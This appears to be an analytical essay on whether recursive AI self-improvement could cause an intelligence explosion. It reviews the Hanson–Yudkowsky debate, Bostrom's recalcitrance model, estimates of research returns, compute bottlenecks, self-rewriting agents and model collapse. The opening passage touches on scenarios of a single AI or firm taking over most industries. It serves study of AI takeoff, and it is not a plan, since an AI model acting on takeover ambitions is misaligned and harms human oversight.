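Hanson thinks people should predict the future with concepts that have proved useful for understanding the past. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the blog posts in which he and Yudkowsky argued about this in 2008. Hanson imagines a company called UberTool, which uses its tools to improve its tools and keeps the improvements secret until it can take over most industries. He asks what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

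The closest real example Hanson knows of is Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build better computer tools. His team built a hypertext system, and in 1968 it gave the first public demonstration of the computer mouse, together with video conferencing and email. Engelbart understood earlier than almost anyone how much such tools could improve one another. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Hanson concludes that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

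Yudkowsky finds the comparison between Engelbart's team and a self-improving AI baffling. Engelbart's tools changed what his team could do but left their brains as they were, whereas an AI could redesign the system that does the designing. Engelbart's case is good evidence that a clever team with better tools doesn't automatically get a slope above one. It is weaker evidence about a system that could improve its own reasoning, and one failure doesn't establish a general rule.

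Hanson also bases a forecast on perhaps four sudden accelerations he counts in the long record of growth. These came with animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. He estimates that another could come within a century, would take a few years at most, and would leave the economy doubling every week to month.

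Hanson uses the same record to test Yudkowsky's theory that the greatest accelerations come from changes to the process that does the improving. If the theory were right, human culture should have mattered far more than farming or industry, but Hanson says that all three raised growth rates by similar amounts. He also doubts that writing caused farming or that scientific thinking alone caused industry. Yudkowsky replies that farming hadn't even occurred to him as a major innovation, because he is interested in the power to design things rather than economic output.

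Yudkowsky objects more broadly that people can get different forecasts by choosing different past events. The inventor Ray Kurzweil extrapolates from Moore's law, while an online critic put the singularity in the class of "beliefs in coming of a new world" and gave it a success rate of zero. Forecasts from past cases work well for this year's Christmas shopping because it closely resembles last year's. A self-improving AI might not resemble farming or industry closely enough for such forecasts to work.

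Hanson's forecast implies rapid change. An economy that doubled every month would grow about 4,000-fold in a year. But he expects many people, firms and machines to share in the growth, so his account is a stronger case against a single AI taking over than against a sudden acceleration.

### Bostrom's model of recalcitrance

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a simple model of the process in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, writes it as

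dI/dt = O / R.

I is the system's intelligence, O is the optimisation power (design effort weighted by its quality), and R is the recalcitrance (the effort needed to raise intelligence by one unit). If the AI supplies all the effort, in proportion to its intelligence, growth depends only on how recalcitrance changes as intelligence rises. The different ways it can change correspond to different values of β in the growth law when λ is 1.

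| Recalcitrance | β | r | Growth of intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls as 1/I | 0 | infinite | infinite at a finite date |
| Constant | 1 | 1 | exponential |
| Rises as √I | 1.5 | 0.67 | as the square of time |
| Rises as I | 2 | 0.5 | linear |

In Bostrom's most dramatic version, recalcitrance falls as 1/I. According to Thorstad, intelligence then doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. We get the same figures if outside effort alone would double intelligence every 18 months and the AI initially contributes as much effort as everyone else combined. As in Solomonoff's model, a fixed amount of effort always brings the same percentage improvement, so ideas never get harder to find.

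Benthall objects that recalcitrance might rise with intelligence, as it would if a system found the easy improvements first. In his variant, both effort and recalcitrance rise linearly:

dI/dt = (aI + b) / (cI + d).

As I grows, the constants b and d matter less, and the growth rate approaches a/c. Intelligence therefore grows linearly in the long run, and Benthall concludes that there would be no explosion. But this growth has no ceiling, and it could still be fast if a/c is large. He offers no evidence that recalcitrance rises in exact proportion to intelligence, and says the argument isn't decisive.

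Benthall tries to make the case more concrete by looking at prediction, which he considers an essential part of intelligence. A system that predicts by updating its beliefs on evidence can improve by calculating more accurately, calculating faster, starting with better assumptions or getting better data. He argues that accuracy can't exceed perfection, speed is limited by the hardware, the system has no intelligent way to improve its starting assumptions without data, and better data has to come from the outside world.

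These limits exist, but Benthall doesn't estimate how far from them an AI would start. A system that used its hardware very inefficiently could become far more capable before it reached any of them. An AI doing AI research could also generate much of its data by running experiments on computers, although that would take time and computing power.

Thorstad objects that Bostrom gives too little reason to expect low recalcitrance. Some of Bostrom's scenarios are plausible but limited. Engineers who had copied a human brain onto a computer could probably make some quick improvements to it, but Bostrom concedes that returns might soon diminish. An AI could read the whole Library of Congress, but humanity already has that knowledge and has made only limited progress with it. More hardware would also help, though not necessarily enough. Bostrom also suggests that a single software insight might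 produce superintelligence, or that an AI might become good enough at general reasoning to improve itself rapidly. Thorstad says these two suggestions merely restate the hope of an explosion.

Thorstad also disputes Bostrom's use of Moore's law. Bostrom supposes that a system's capability doubles every 18 months with roughly constant effort, and says this roughly matches the historical record. But the effort needed to double chip capacity rose eighteenfold, so Thorstad concludes that recalcitrance was rising.

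That conclusion depends on the scale. In Bostrom's model, recalcitrance is the effort needed per unit of improvement, not per doubling. Between 1971 and 2014, transistor counts and their yearly increases both grew about three-million-fold. If we measure capability in transistors, recalcitrance fell by a factor of more than 100,000, even though effort rose eighteenfold. If we instead measure capability as the logarithm of the transistor count, it rose steadily and recalcitrance rose eighteenfold. Thorstad has a good argument that computers didn't become millions of times more intelligent, but we can't determine from the history of chips which measure to use for AI.

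### Complexity and small advantages

Naam's argument for a low slope comes from computational complexity theory, which studies how quickly the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. If adding one item to a problem doubles the work, a computer a million times faster can handle only about 20 more items in the same time. In a more general version of the argument, most of the important problems are like this, so even a far better AI would solve only slightly larger problems and gain only slightly more from doing so.

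Gwern replies that two systems can face the same steep rise in difficulty and still differ enormously in speed, because the theory leaves out the quality of code and hardware. Go becomes intractable in this sense as the board grows, but programs already play it far better than people do.

He also argues that small advantages can have large effects. A horse can win a race by a fraction of a second, and an investor who beats the market by 1 per cent a year can become very rich. In chess, the best program of 2016 had a rating of 3358, against a peak of 2882 for Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the strongest human player ever. At these ratings, the program would be expected to score about 94 per cent in a single game. If we treat that as its chance of winning each game, it would win 99.8 per cent of five-game matches.

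Gwern finds the same pattern in animals. A cat has about 760 million neurons and a person has 86 billion, or 113 times as many. He thinks adding neurons must have brought diminishing returns, and that people may not be that much more intelligent on an absolute scale. Yet people have remade the planet and driven many other species to extinction. This is compatible with Yudkowsky's claim that returns did not diminish, because Gwern measures the gain per neuron and Yudkowsky measures the gain per unit of natural selection.

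These examples are a strong argument that AI could be harmful even if the slope is low. They don't show that the slope is high, since an AI could win nearly every contest with people and still be unable to build a much better successor.

One of Gwern's points bears on the slope. Scientific output may depend on several abilities multiplied together, such as motivation, intelligence and creativity. If there are three and each improves by 10 per cent, output rises by about 33 per cent. This would explain how modest differences between people could produce large differences in what they invent, as Chalmers supposed in Turing's case. But how much the extra output improves the next AI depends on how hard the remaining improvements are to find, which Gwern doesn't estimate.

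## Estimates from records of research effort and AI progress

Researchers can estimate the returns ratio r from records of human research, whereas evolution and the history of invention don't provide a figure for the slope. To estimate r, they divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research input.

One of the newest estimates comes from Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. Tadepalli, a researcher at the AI policy organisation GovAI, puts the growth of AI efficiency at 0.92 a year and the growth of staff at leading AI companies at 0.86, so

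r = 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07.

These are logarithmic rates (a quantity that doubles every year grows at 0.69), so efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year and staff about 2.4-fold. If AI took over all the research, r stayed at 1.07 and λ were 1, each doubling of efficiency would take about 4 per cent less time than the one before. But if efficiency had grown at 0.80 instead of 0.92, r would be 0.93 and each doubling would take about 5 per cent longer than the one before.

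### Chips, the economy and chess

The best-known use of this method is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two colleagues. Thorstad's figure for the growth in research effort behind Moore's law comes from this paper. That effort doubled about four times between 1971 and 2014, while transistor counts doubled about 21 times, so r for chips was about 5.

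The same paper's figures for the whole US economy give a much lower r. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, reanalyse these data, in which output is productivity, or how much the economy produces from given amounts of labour and capital. Between 1948 and 2014, productivity grew by 1.41 per cent a year and research input by 5.15 per cent, so r was about 0.27. Bloom's team reported 0.32, and Erdil and colleagues get 0.25 from a statistical model that allows for random fluctuations. These methods give similar values for the economy, but r for chips is more than fifteen times as high.

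Progress in chips didn't explode despite an r of 5, because people did the research and better chips didn't produce more researchers. The figure also covers all research spending, including equipment. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that only labour grows in a software intelligence explosion, so the relevant r is lower than one that counts growth in every input.

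The value of r also depends on how we measure output. If we counted the square of the number of transistors, r for chips would be 10. For AI, a natural measure is the number of AI researchers that the same computers can support. Doubling the productivity of the US economy doesn't double its supply of researchers, so we can't use its low r as a forecast for AI.

Chess software is a closer comparison and has unusually good records. Developers frequently updated the free chess program Stockfish between 2013 and 2024, and Erdil and colleagues tracked how much less computing power it needed to reach the same standard of play. They estimate r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, which Tadepalli converts to a range of 0.53 to 1.12. Part of the gain came from a single jump in 2020, when developers added neural networks. A record that ended in 2019 would probably have given a lower r, so the estimate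 depends partly on whether the period includes a rare breakthrough.

*GATE* (2025), the paper on Epoch AI's model of automation and the economy, summarises Erdil and colleagues' results across several software fields as an r of about 1.25. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls their work the most detailed study to date of returns to software research, but treats the evidence for accelerating growth as inconclusive.

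### Estimates for AI software

In their Forethought report, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson compare growth in efficiency with growth in the number of researchers in several fields, and estimate that r is between 1 and 4. The rates of progress behind this range vary widely. The computing power needed to train an image-recognition system to a fixed standard halved about every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. The halving time was 4 to 6 months for translation, 4 months for the board game Go and 25 days for the video game Dota, although these figures came from shorter and rougher records.

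For language models, Epoch AI estimated a halving time of about 8 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 5 to 14 months. Another analysis found that the cost of running models of equal quality halved about every 3.6 months, partly because hardware got cheaper and profit margins fell. Forethought's figure of six months, used earlier, is roughly midway between the two. If AI moved to a very different kind of software, the record of algorithms in general might be a better guide. That record is mixed, and in one analysis close to half the classes of algorithms had barely become more efficient over several decades.

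Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, measure research input by counting published papers on deep learning and on each field in a public database. They compare these counts with earlier estimates of each field's progress, which give only an average rate and no year-by-year record. So they start with a wide range of possible values for λ and β and use Bayesian inference to see which ones fit. With so little data, the results depend partly on the starting assumptions.

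Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Forethought, 2025) bases its estimate on computer vision and uses it in a simulation of takeoff. The table compares this estimate with the others, using Tadepalli's summary and the intervals that Chan and colleagues report.

| Source | Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
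| Forethought | Several fields | none | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Reinforcement learning | above 1 | 0.38–2.71 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

The ranges aren't strictly comparable, because Ho and Whitfill give 90 per cent intervals, the chess and Tadepalli ranges are 95 per cent intervals, and Forethought's range reflects differences between fields. Still, most of the central estimates are above one, and most of the intervals extend below it.

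The two estimates for language models differ mainly in the denominator of r, the growth rate of research input. If efficiency grows at about 1 a year, an r of 1.89 implies that research input grew at only about 0.5 a year. That rate is plausible if input is measured by published papers, but the staff of leading AI companies grew much faster. Tadepalli's lower r therefore doesn't mean that he found slower technical progress.

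### What counts as research effort

Bloom's team had similar trouble measuring research effort. They wanted to include the falling price of light, but it depended on research into electric generators, compact fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, and they didn't know how to add up all the relevant research. They published only the cases in which they trusted the match between research and results.

In AI, ideas move easily between fields and between universities and companies. Ho and Whitfill give the example of residual connections, a design feature that is common in language models but drew heavily on computer vision research, which a count of language papers leaves out. A count of OpenAI's staff also leaves out the academic research that OpenAI uses. Ho and Whitfill suspect that a wider count would show research input growing more slowly, which would raise r.

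The effect could be large. Tadepalli notes that research and engineering staff across the whole sector grew by only about 23 per cent a year, or 0.21 on the logarithmic scale. Dividing 0.92 by 0.21 gives an r of 4.4, which is higher than any central estimate in the table. That is probably too high, since many of those people may contribute little to the best models. But nobody has established how much they contribute, and r could be just above one or well above it depending on the answer.

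A headcount also treats every researcher as equally productive. If a company triples its staff and the new people are less productive than the old ones, its real research input less than triples, and r is higher than an estimate based on headcount.

Even a perfect count wouldn't show that the research caused the progress, because the growth law fits almost any two series that rise smoothly. In the US data, researchers and productivity have a correlation of 0.974, which makes it nearly impossible to separate λ from β. Erdil and colleagues calculate that 67 years of data are worth only about three independent observations for this purpose. They often couldn't reject a λ of zero, which would mean that research effort had no effect on progress, though that seems very unlikely.

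### Can labour replace computing power?

AI companies increased their computing power even faster than their staff, so some of the progress attributed to researchers in these estimates may have come from larger experiments. Ho and Whitfill examine this with figures for OpenAI after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Staff grew at 0.85 a year and spending on computing power at 1.3, while Ho and Whitfill estimate that the training efficiency of language models grew at about 1.1. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of staff alone would give an r of 1.29.

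To include computing power, Ho and Whitfill weight each input by its share of research spending. OpenAI's 2024 budget had $1 billion for research computing and $700 million for salaries, which makes computing's share 59 per cent. The share rises to about 75 per cent if the calculation counts only research staff, includes their equity and defines research more broadly. They use 67 per cent, midway between the two. With that weight, research input grew at 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 = 1.15, and r is 1.1 / 1.15, or about 0.96.

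This is the return when both the number of researchers and computing power grow. If computing power is fixed, doubling the number of researchers would raise research input by only 26 per cent, on the common assumption that each input contributes in proportion to its share of spending (economists call this a Cobb–Douglas function). The effective r is then a third of the original value, or about 0.32. The same correction would cut the estimate for language models from 1.89 to 0.63, and the top of its interval from 3.21 to 1.07.

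Davidson made smaller corrections in an online post that predates the Forethought report. He lowered his median estimate to about 3 because growth in computing power had helped researchers run experiments. He didn't lower it further at that step because the most important experiments are nearly as large as the training runs for the best models, and those runs had grown too, so researchers couldn't necessarily run more of these experiments. He then lowered the estimate again because each increase in scale may have exposed new easy discoveries, which wouldn't happen in a software explosion on fixed hardware.

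The size of the correction depends on how easily labour can replace computing power. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, the percentage change in the mix of two inputs that a company chooses when their relative price changes by 1 per cent. If the elasticity is above one, enough researchers can make up for a fixed stock of computers, but if it is below one, the computers eventually limit progress, however many researchers there are. In the Cobb–Douglas case, the elasticity is exactly one.

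Whether and when progress hits such a limit depends heavily on the elasticity σ. If σ is below one and the two inputs have equal weight, unlimited labour can speed up research by at most a factor of 2^(σ/(1−σ)).

| Elasticity of substitution | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| 0 | none |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.61 | 3 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 1 or more | no limit |

In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson uses an elasticity equivalent to 0.83, which limits progress to about 30 times the old speed. Computing power could therefore be a bottleneck and still allow a fast takeoff. With an elasticity of 0.5, the limit would be only twice the old speed. Davidson quotes a post in which Epoch AI said it knew of no good estimate of how strongly the two inputs depend on each other.

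Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power. They fitted two versions of the same economic model to data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. The first version counts all the computing power used for research and gives an elasticity of 2.58 (standard error 0.34). If this estimate is right, labour and computing power are good substitutes, and a fixed supply of computing power need not stop an explosion.

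The second version counts computing power in frontier-sized experiments. Suppose a company gets ten times as much computing power, but its best model also takes ten times as much to train. Its research computing grows tenfold in the first version but stays the same in the second. The estimated elasticity in the second version is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. An elasticity can't be negative in this kind of model, but the estimate is within one standard error of zero. If the elasticity were zero, research would need labour and experiments in fixed proportions, so adding researchers without adding experiments would achieve nothing.

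So data from the same four companies can support opposite conclusions, and the disagreement is as much about how AI research works as about statistics. If researchers can reliably predict from tests on a small model how an idea will work in a large one, the first version is closer to the truth. Chan and colleagues note that some predictions from very small experiments already work and that more research might improve them. But small experiments may reveal little about methods that matter only at the largest scales.

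More efficient software doesn't necessarily remove the bottleneck either. It lets a company run more experiments of a given size on the same computers, but it also lets the company train a more powerful model, which may require larger experiments. The two effects cancel if experiments have to grow in proportion to the best models. Otherwise, software progress lets the company run more and more experiments on the same computers, and a fixed stock of computers is less of an obstacle than it seems.

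### Efficiency and the share of tasks

All these estimates of r treat AI labour as interchangeable. Tadepalli objects that, if this were true, some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He therefore divides research into many different tasks, which complement one another, and lets AI improve in two ways:

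- **Efficiency** is the amount of work that AI does with a unit of computing power on tasks it can already do. Doing one of those tasks better also counts as efficiency.
- **Capability** is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. People have to do the rest.

Efficiency alone can't produce an explosion in this model. Suppose AI does 90 per cent of the tasks, in unlimited quantities, and the human researchers all move to the remaining tenth. If tasks can't substitute for one another at all, research can go at most ten times as fast as it would with people alone. With Tadepalli's preferred elasticity of substitution of 0.61 between tasks, the limit is about 370 times. Research can't go faster than that unless AI learns to do more of the tasks.

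Capability alone isn't enough either. Suppose a company's computers can run AI equivalent to its human staff. If AI learned to do every task, total research labour would at most double, because the same computers would have to cover more work. Efficiency gains keep adding researchers, as population growth did in Jones's account of past technology.

An explosion therefore requires two returns ratios to be above one. The efficiency ratio is r, which Tadepalli estimates at 1.07. The capability ratio concerns the limit that tasks only humans can do place on research. It is the number of times this limit doubles each time cumulative research input doubles.

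Nobody publishes a full record of which AI research tasks AI can do, so Tadepalli estimates the capability ratio from METR's time horizons. He assumes that AI can do every task that takes a skilled person up to a certain number of hours, and none that take longer. He can then calculate how fast the automated share of work is growing from the growth of the horizon and the distribution of research hours across tasks of different lengths. He estimates that distribution from 96 tasks that METR timed with human professionals, and finds that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work that people still have to do.

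The full calculation is

capability ratio = (k × s × h) / ((1 − σ) × R) = (1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) / (0.39 × 0.86),

which is 3.45 before he rounds the inputs.

- k is 1.31 and describes how quickly work thins out at greater task lengths.
- s is 0.46, the share of growth in time horizons that came from software and not from more training computation.
- h is 1.93, the growth rate of the horizon, which corresponds to doubling every 131 days.
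- σ is 0.61, the elasticity of substitution between tasks.
- R is 0.86, the growth rate of research staff.

This approach avoids the main objection to time horizons as a scale, because it doesn't assume that equal numbers of hours represent equal amounts of capability. But the figure of 3.45 is uncertain. Tadepalli estimates k from the range above four hours, which includes only 15 of the 96 tasks, the longest of which took 18.5 hours. Starting the range at one hour instead lowers k to 0.52 and the capability ratio to about 1.4. Setting σ to zero has almost the same effect, and making both changes lowers the ratio to about 0.5. METR's tasks also have a clear scope and automatic scoring, which much real research lacks.

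Tadepalli runs 200,000 simulations with different values for the six inputs. The 95 per cent interval is 0.45 to 2.52 for the efficiency ratio and 0.60 to 8.22 for the capability ratio. Both ratios exceed one in 49 per cent of the simulations. Only the capability ratio does in 37 per cent, only the efficiency ratio in 7 per cent, and neither in the remaining 7 per cent.

The 49 per cent is the share of simulations that meet both conditions when he draws the inputs from ranges meant to span the published evidence. He warns that it is not the probability of an explosion, and other reasonable ranges would give a different share. The data are also noisy and come from past AI development, in which people did most of the research. A more robust result is that efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80 per cent of the simulations.

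The growth rate of efficiency matters more than anything else in the model. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth lead to an explosion, compared with 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth. Tadepalli's figure of 0.92 is a weighted average of four estimates, and r changes a great deal if we use each estimate alone.

| Evidence on efficiency | Growth rate | Weight | r if used alone |
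|---|---|---|---|
| Price of running language models, adjusted for cheaper hardware | 1.17 | 1/2 | 1.36 |
| Computing power for training language models | 0.99 | 1/6 | 1.15 |
| Computing power for training image-recognition systems | 0.92 | 1/6 | 1.07 |
| Language-model improvements that work at any scale | 0.09 | 1/6 | 0.10 |

The last estimate comes from experiments in which researchers retrained older designs with and without particular innovations. The researchers accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Nearly all of it came from changes whose benefits depend on scale, while improvements that work at any scale contributed only about 2.6-fold. Chan and colleagues give the transformer, the design behind modern language models, as an example of a change that helps much more with a lot of computing power.

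It isn't clear that 0.09 is the right rate for a software explosion. A company with a large, fixed stock of computers could still benefit from methods that work only at large scale. But it could no longer make old methods more valuable, or find new ones, by moving to larger computers. In Tadepalli's simulations, 95 per cent of the values for efficiency growth lie between 0.42 and 2.02, so few are near 0.09. If he is right to give 0.09 a one-sixth weight in the average, a share of 49 per cent is probably too high.

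The model also omits computing power for experiments, which Tadepalli recognises as one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds shortages of training computation and data. The model also leaves out factors that could speed up progress. It would treat an AI with much better judgement than any person about which research to pursue only as a more efficient worker on that task. It also assumes that people always keep some share of the tasks, however small, so it can't represent complete automation.

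### Applying past returns to AI researchers

Even a perfect estimate of r for human research might not apply to millions of AI researchers. Most existing estimates use the efficiency of training, but the number of AI researchers depends on the efficiency of running them. Better training might produce more capable researchers rather than more of them, and if no number of ordinary researchers can replace the more capable ones, those gains could matter more than the estimates imply. Most estimates also leave out improvements that developers make after the main phase of training, such as better use of tools, and including them would raise r.

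However, the growth law may not hold in an explosion, because economists tested it on research that grew by a few per cent a year, and research labour might then grow by orders of magnitude within a few years. The law sets no limit on how much work can happen in parallel, so it implies that enough researchers could make any amount of progress almost immediately. Ho and Whitfill point out that even infinitely many top AI researchers couldn't make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would have to wait for experiments to finish and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

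The speed of an explosion is even less certain than its direction, because it depends on λ and β separately. Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's results for the three fields and get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, the same combination as in Li and colleagues' example. If efficiency at first doubles in 4.5 months, they calculate that progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months, when five weeks would bring as much progress as a year does now. (Solving the growth law exactly gives 15 months, because progress also speeds up during each doubling.)

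But a λ of 1.40 means ten times as many researchers would make progress 25 times as fast, which Ho and Whitfill consider unrealistic. They trust the ratio of λ to β more than either value. If we keep r at 1.39 but set λ to 1, the tenfold speed-up takes 21 months. With a λ of 0.5, which allows for a lot of duplicated effort, it takes three and a half years.

Ho and Whitfill doubt that more analysis of the same records will settle these questions, and recommend experiments. One experiment could give researchers randomly chosen amounts of computing power and measure how much less they discover when they have less of it. Other experiments could test whether methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones. The largest tests would need enough computing power to train a leading model, so only a few organisations could run them.

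## Experiments and laboratory records of AI improving AI

People did nearly all the research behind the estimates of r. Since 2023, researchers have built small systems in which an AI does the improving, and AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their research AI does.

The small systems most closely resemble the series of AIs in the explosion argument, where each designs the next. If an experimenter scores the system after every round, the ratio of each gain to the one before it estimates the slope on the scale used for scoring.

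### Agents that rewrite their own code

*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) sorts self-improving systems by the part that changes. In Self-Refine, a language model criticises its own answer and writes a better one, so only the model's input text changes. Other systems build a library of skills or adjust the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). The most ambitious agents rewrite their own scaffold, the software around the model.

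The Self-Taught Optimizer of 2023 was an early example of an agent that rewrites its scaffold. The Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025 also keeps an archive of agents. Its name refers to a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, in which an agent may rewrite any part of its code once it has proved the change is beneficial. Such proofs are impractical, so the real systems test each change on a benchmark instead.

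Two successors change how the system chooses among agents. The Huxley Gödel Machine estimates how well an agent's descendants will do, because an agent that is good at the test tasks isn't necessarily good at producing better agents. The Red Queen Gödel Machine lets the evaluators evolve along with the agents.

Most of these loops level off quickly, according to Zhang and colleagues. Self-Refine stops improving after a few rounds. Models often fail to correct an error even when told where it is, and without outside feedback their revisions can make an answer worse. The Darwin Gödel Machine still needs people to supply benchmarks and criteria.

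This is evidence of a slope below one for these systems, but the slope for AI research as a whole could be higher. When an agent changes only its scaffold, the underlying model stays the same. Suppose the model could solve 80 per cent of the test tasks with the best possible scaffold, the first scaffold solves 20 per cent, and each rewrite closes half the remaining gap. The scores are 20, 50, 65 and 72.5, so each gain is half the previous one. That ratio measures how fast the agent uses up the improvements available in its scaffold, and leaves out anything a better agent might contribute to training the next model.

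The 100 per cent cap on benchmark scores also lowers the ratio, as it did for the system that halved its errors every generation.

Searching through many variants can produce gains even if no agent is a better designer than the last. Suppose an agent makes random variants of itself whose scores have a standard deviation of 5 points. On average, the best of 10 variants scores 7.7 points above the mean, the best of 100 scores 12.5 above, and the best of 1,000 scores 16.2 above. Someone who recorded the best score at each stage would see gains of 7.7, 4.8 and 3.7, and might infer a slope between 0.6 and 0.8. To rule out search as the explanation, an experimenter would have to give the original agent just as many attempts.

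The ratio is also sensitive to chance. A score of 50 per cent on 100 tasks has a standard error of 5 points. If each round uses new tasks, the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 7 points, so the ratio of two ten-point gains would be almost meaningless.

### Training on a model's own output

A model can also write the training data for its successor. If each generation learns only from the last one's output, successive models can lose variety and get worse, a problem called model collapse. Zhang and colleagues describe collapse as a separate obstacle, because it would affect even a system that understood itself perfectly.

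A simple calculation shows how it happens. Suppose the real data follow a bell curve with a variance (a measure of spread) of 1. The first model is a bell curve fitted to 100 real examples, the second is fitted to 100 examples drawn from the first, and so on. A sample of 100 varies slightly less around its own average than the full population does, so the fitted variance falls by an average of 1 per cent per generation. After 100 generations it averages 0.37, and after 500 it averages 0.007. Rare cases disappear first, and eventually the models produce almost the same thing every time.

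Here the design function is f(v) = 0.99v, where v is the variance. Its slope is close to one, but its only fixed point is zero, so every generation is worse than the last and the level condition fails.

Fresh data can prevent the collapse. If 10 of the 100 examples in each generation come from the real world, the design function is roughly f(v) = 0.891v + 0.104, and the variance settles at about 0.95. The lower slope helps because each model depends less on the previous model's errors.

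Keeping the old data works too. If every generation trains on the original examples plus everything earlier models have produced, each new batch is a smaller share of the total. Generation t then loses 1/(100t²) of the variance, and these losses add up to at most about 1.6 per cent, however many generations there are.

Zhang and colleagues cite a result that even a tiny fraction of synthetic data can stop larger training sets from improving the performance of real models. A consistent error in the synthetic data can cause this. If 1 per cent of the data is wrong by 10 units in the same direction, the average is wrong by 0.1, and adding more data of the same mixture doesn't reduce that error.

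Some systems have a model judge its own output before training on it. This helps if the model's errors in judging differ from its errors in answering. Suppose a model gets 60 per cent of answers right and judges each answer with 60 per cent accuracy. If its judging errors are independent of its answering errors, 69 per cent of the answers it keeps are right. If it approves all its mistakes along with its correct answers, the figure stays at 60 per cent. A perfect outside check would raise it to 100 per cent.

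Some fields have perfect or nearly perfect ways to check an answer. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam expects narrow superintelligence in chess, Go, formal mathematics and parts of programming, where machines can generate unlimited training data and verify it without waiting for people or the physical world. Parts of AI research are like this, such as making a program run faster, but other parts are not, such as deciding which research question is worth a year's work.

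### A proposed threshold for self-improvement

Zhang and colleagues suggest that these loops stall because current models lack introspection, which they define as a system's ability to simulate its own operation and evaluate changes to it. The idea comes from von Neumann's critical size for automata. He concluded that a self-reproducing machine needs a working body and a description of that body. Kleene's second recursion theorem, from the theory of computation, guarantees that a program can obtain and use its own source code. Zhang and colleagues use the theorem to construct a program that runs a copy of itself in a simulated computer and tests modifications there.

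They prove that such a program can modify every part of itself, and that no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary modification is an improvement. In their view, current language models have only "quasi-introspection", because the models have incomplete access to their own workings and can do only limited computation per step.

The mathematics shows that introspective programs are possible, but not that AI needs introspection to improve AI. A designer that builds a separate successor has to understand the successor, not itself. Human engineers, for example, built language models without a complete description of their own brains. Zhang and colleagues present introspection only as a possible requirement for fully autonomous self-improvement in their formal setting. Even if they are right, crossing the threshold would only make sustained improvement possible, without determining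 the slope.

### The share of research that AI does

AI companies can observe a much larger system than any in these experiments, but most of their published figures concern how much work AI does. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's staff wrote code by hand until 2023, then used chatbots for short pieces of code, and from 2025 used agents that could write whole files. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that Claude, Anthropic's AI, now writes 80 per cent of the company's code, up from less than 5 per cent before the first version of its coding agent.

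In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of AI's role in its research and development. By that index, Claude "led" 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Naam points out that Claude collaborated on or led more than 90 per cent of the tasks but completed none autonomously.

The share of work that AI does doesn't measure the slope. If Claude led a quarter of a company's projects but did them exactly as well and as fast as the people it replaced, and those people then had nothing else to do, the next model would be no better than it would have been without Claude. But if Claude did only 1 per cent of the work and found a training method that doubled efficiency, the effect on the next model would be large.

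To measure the slope, we would need to find two otherwise identical companies whose models differed by one point on some scale, and compare the models they built next.

Spending figures have the same limitation. Willison (2026) reproduces a chart from OpenAI in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rises from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. Researchers presumably spend this much because they find the agents useful, but spending is an input to research. If it grows faster than progress does, each dollar buys less progress.

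*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* collects several direct tests of models' research ability, with mixed results. When Anthropic compared Claude's research decisions with those of its staff, its Mythos Preview model made the better choice 64 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for models from 2025. Models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem, but they solve few complex debugging problems. In four attempts at autonomous research, Dhruv Trehan and Paras Chopra found weaknesses in both the choice of ideas and their execution.

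OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had achieved an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks lasting a few days under human direction. The claim describes the system's capability without saying how much it improves its successor. Naam finds a much less impressive record in OpenAI's own data. Its models succeeded without human help on 86 per cent of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. The task length at which they succeeded 80 per cent of the time was about 15 minutes, and the July figure was no higher than the average for January to July.

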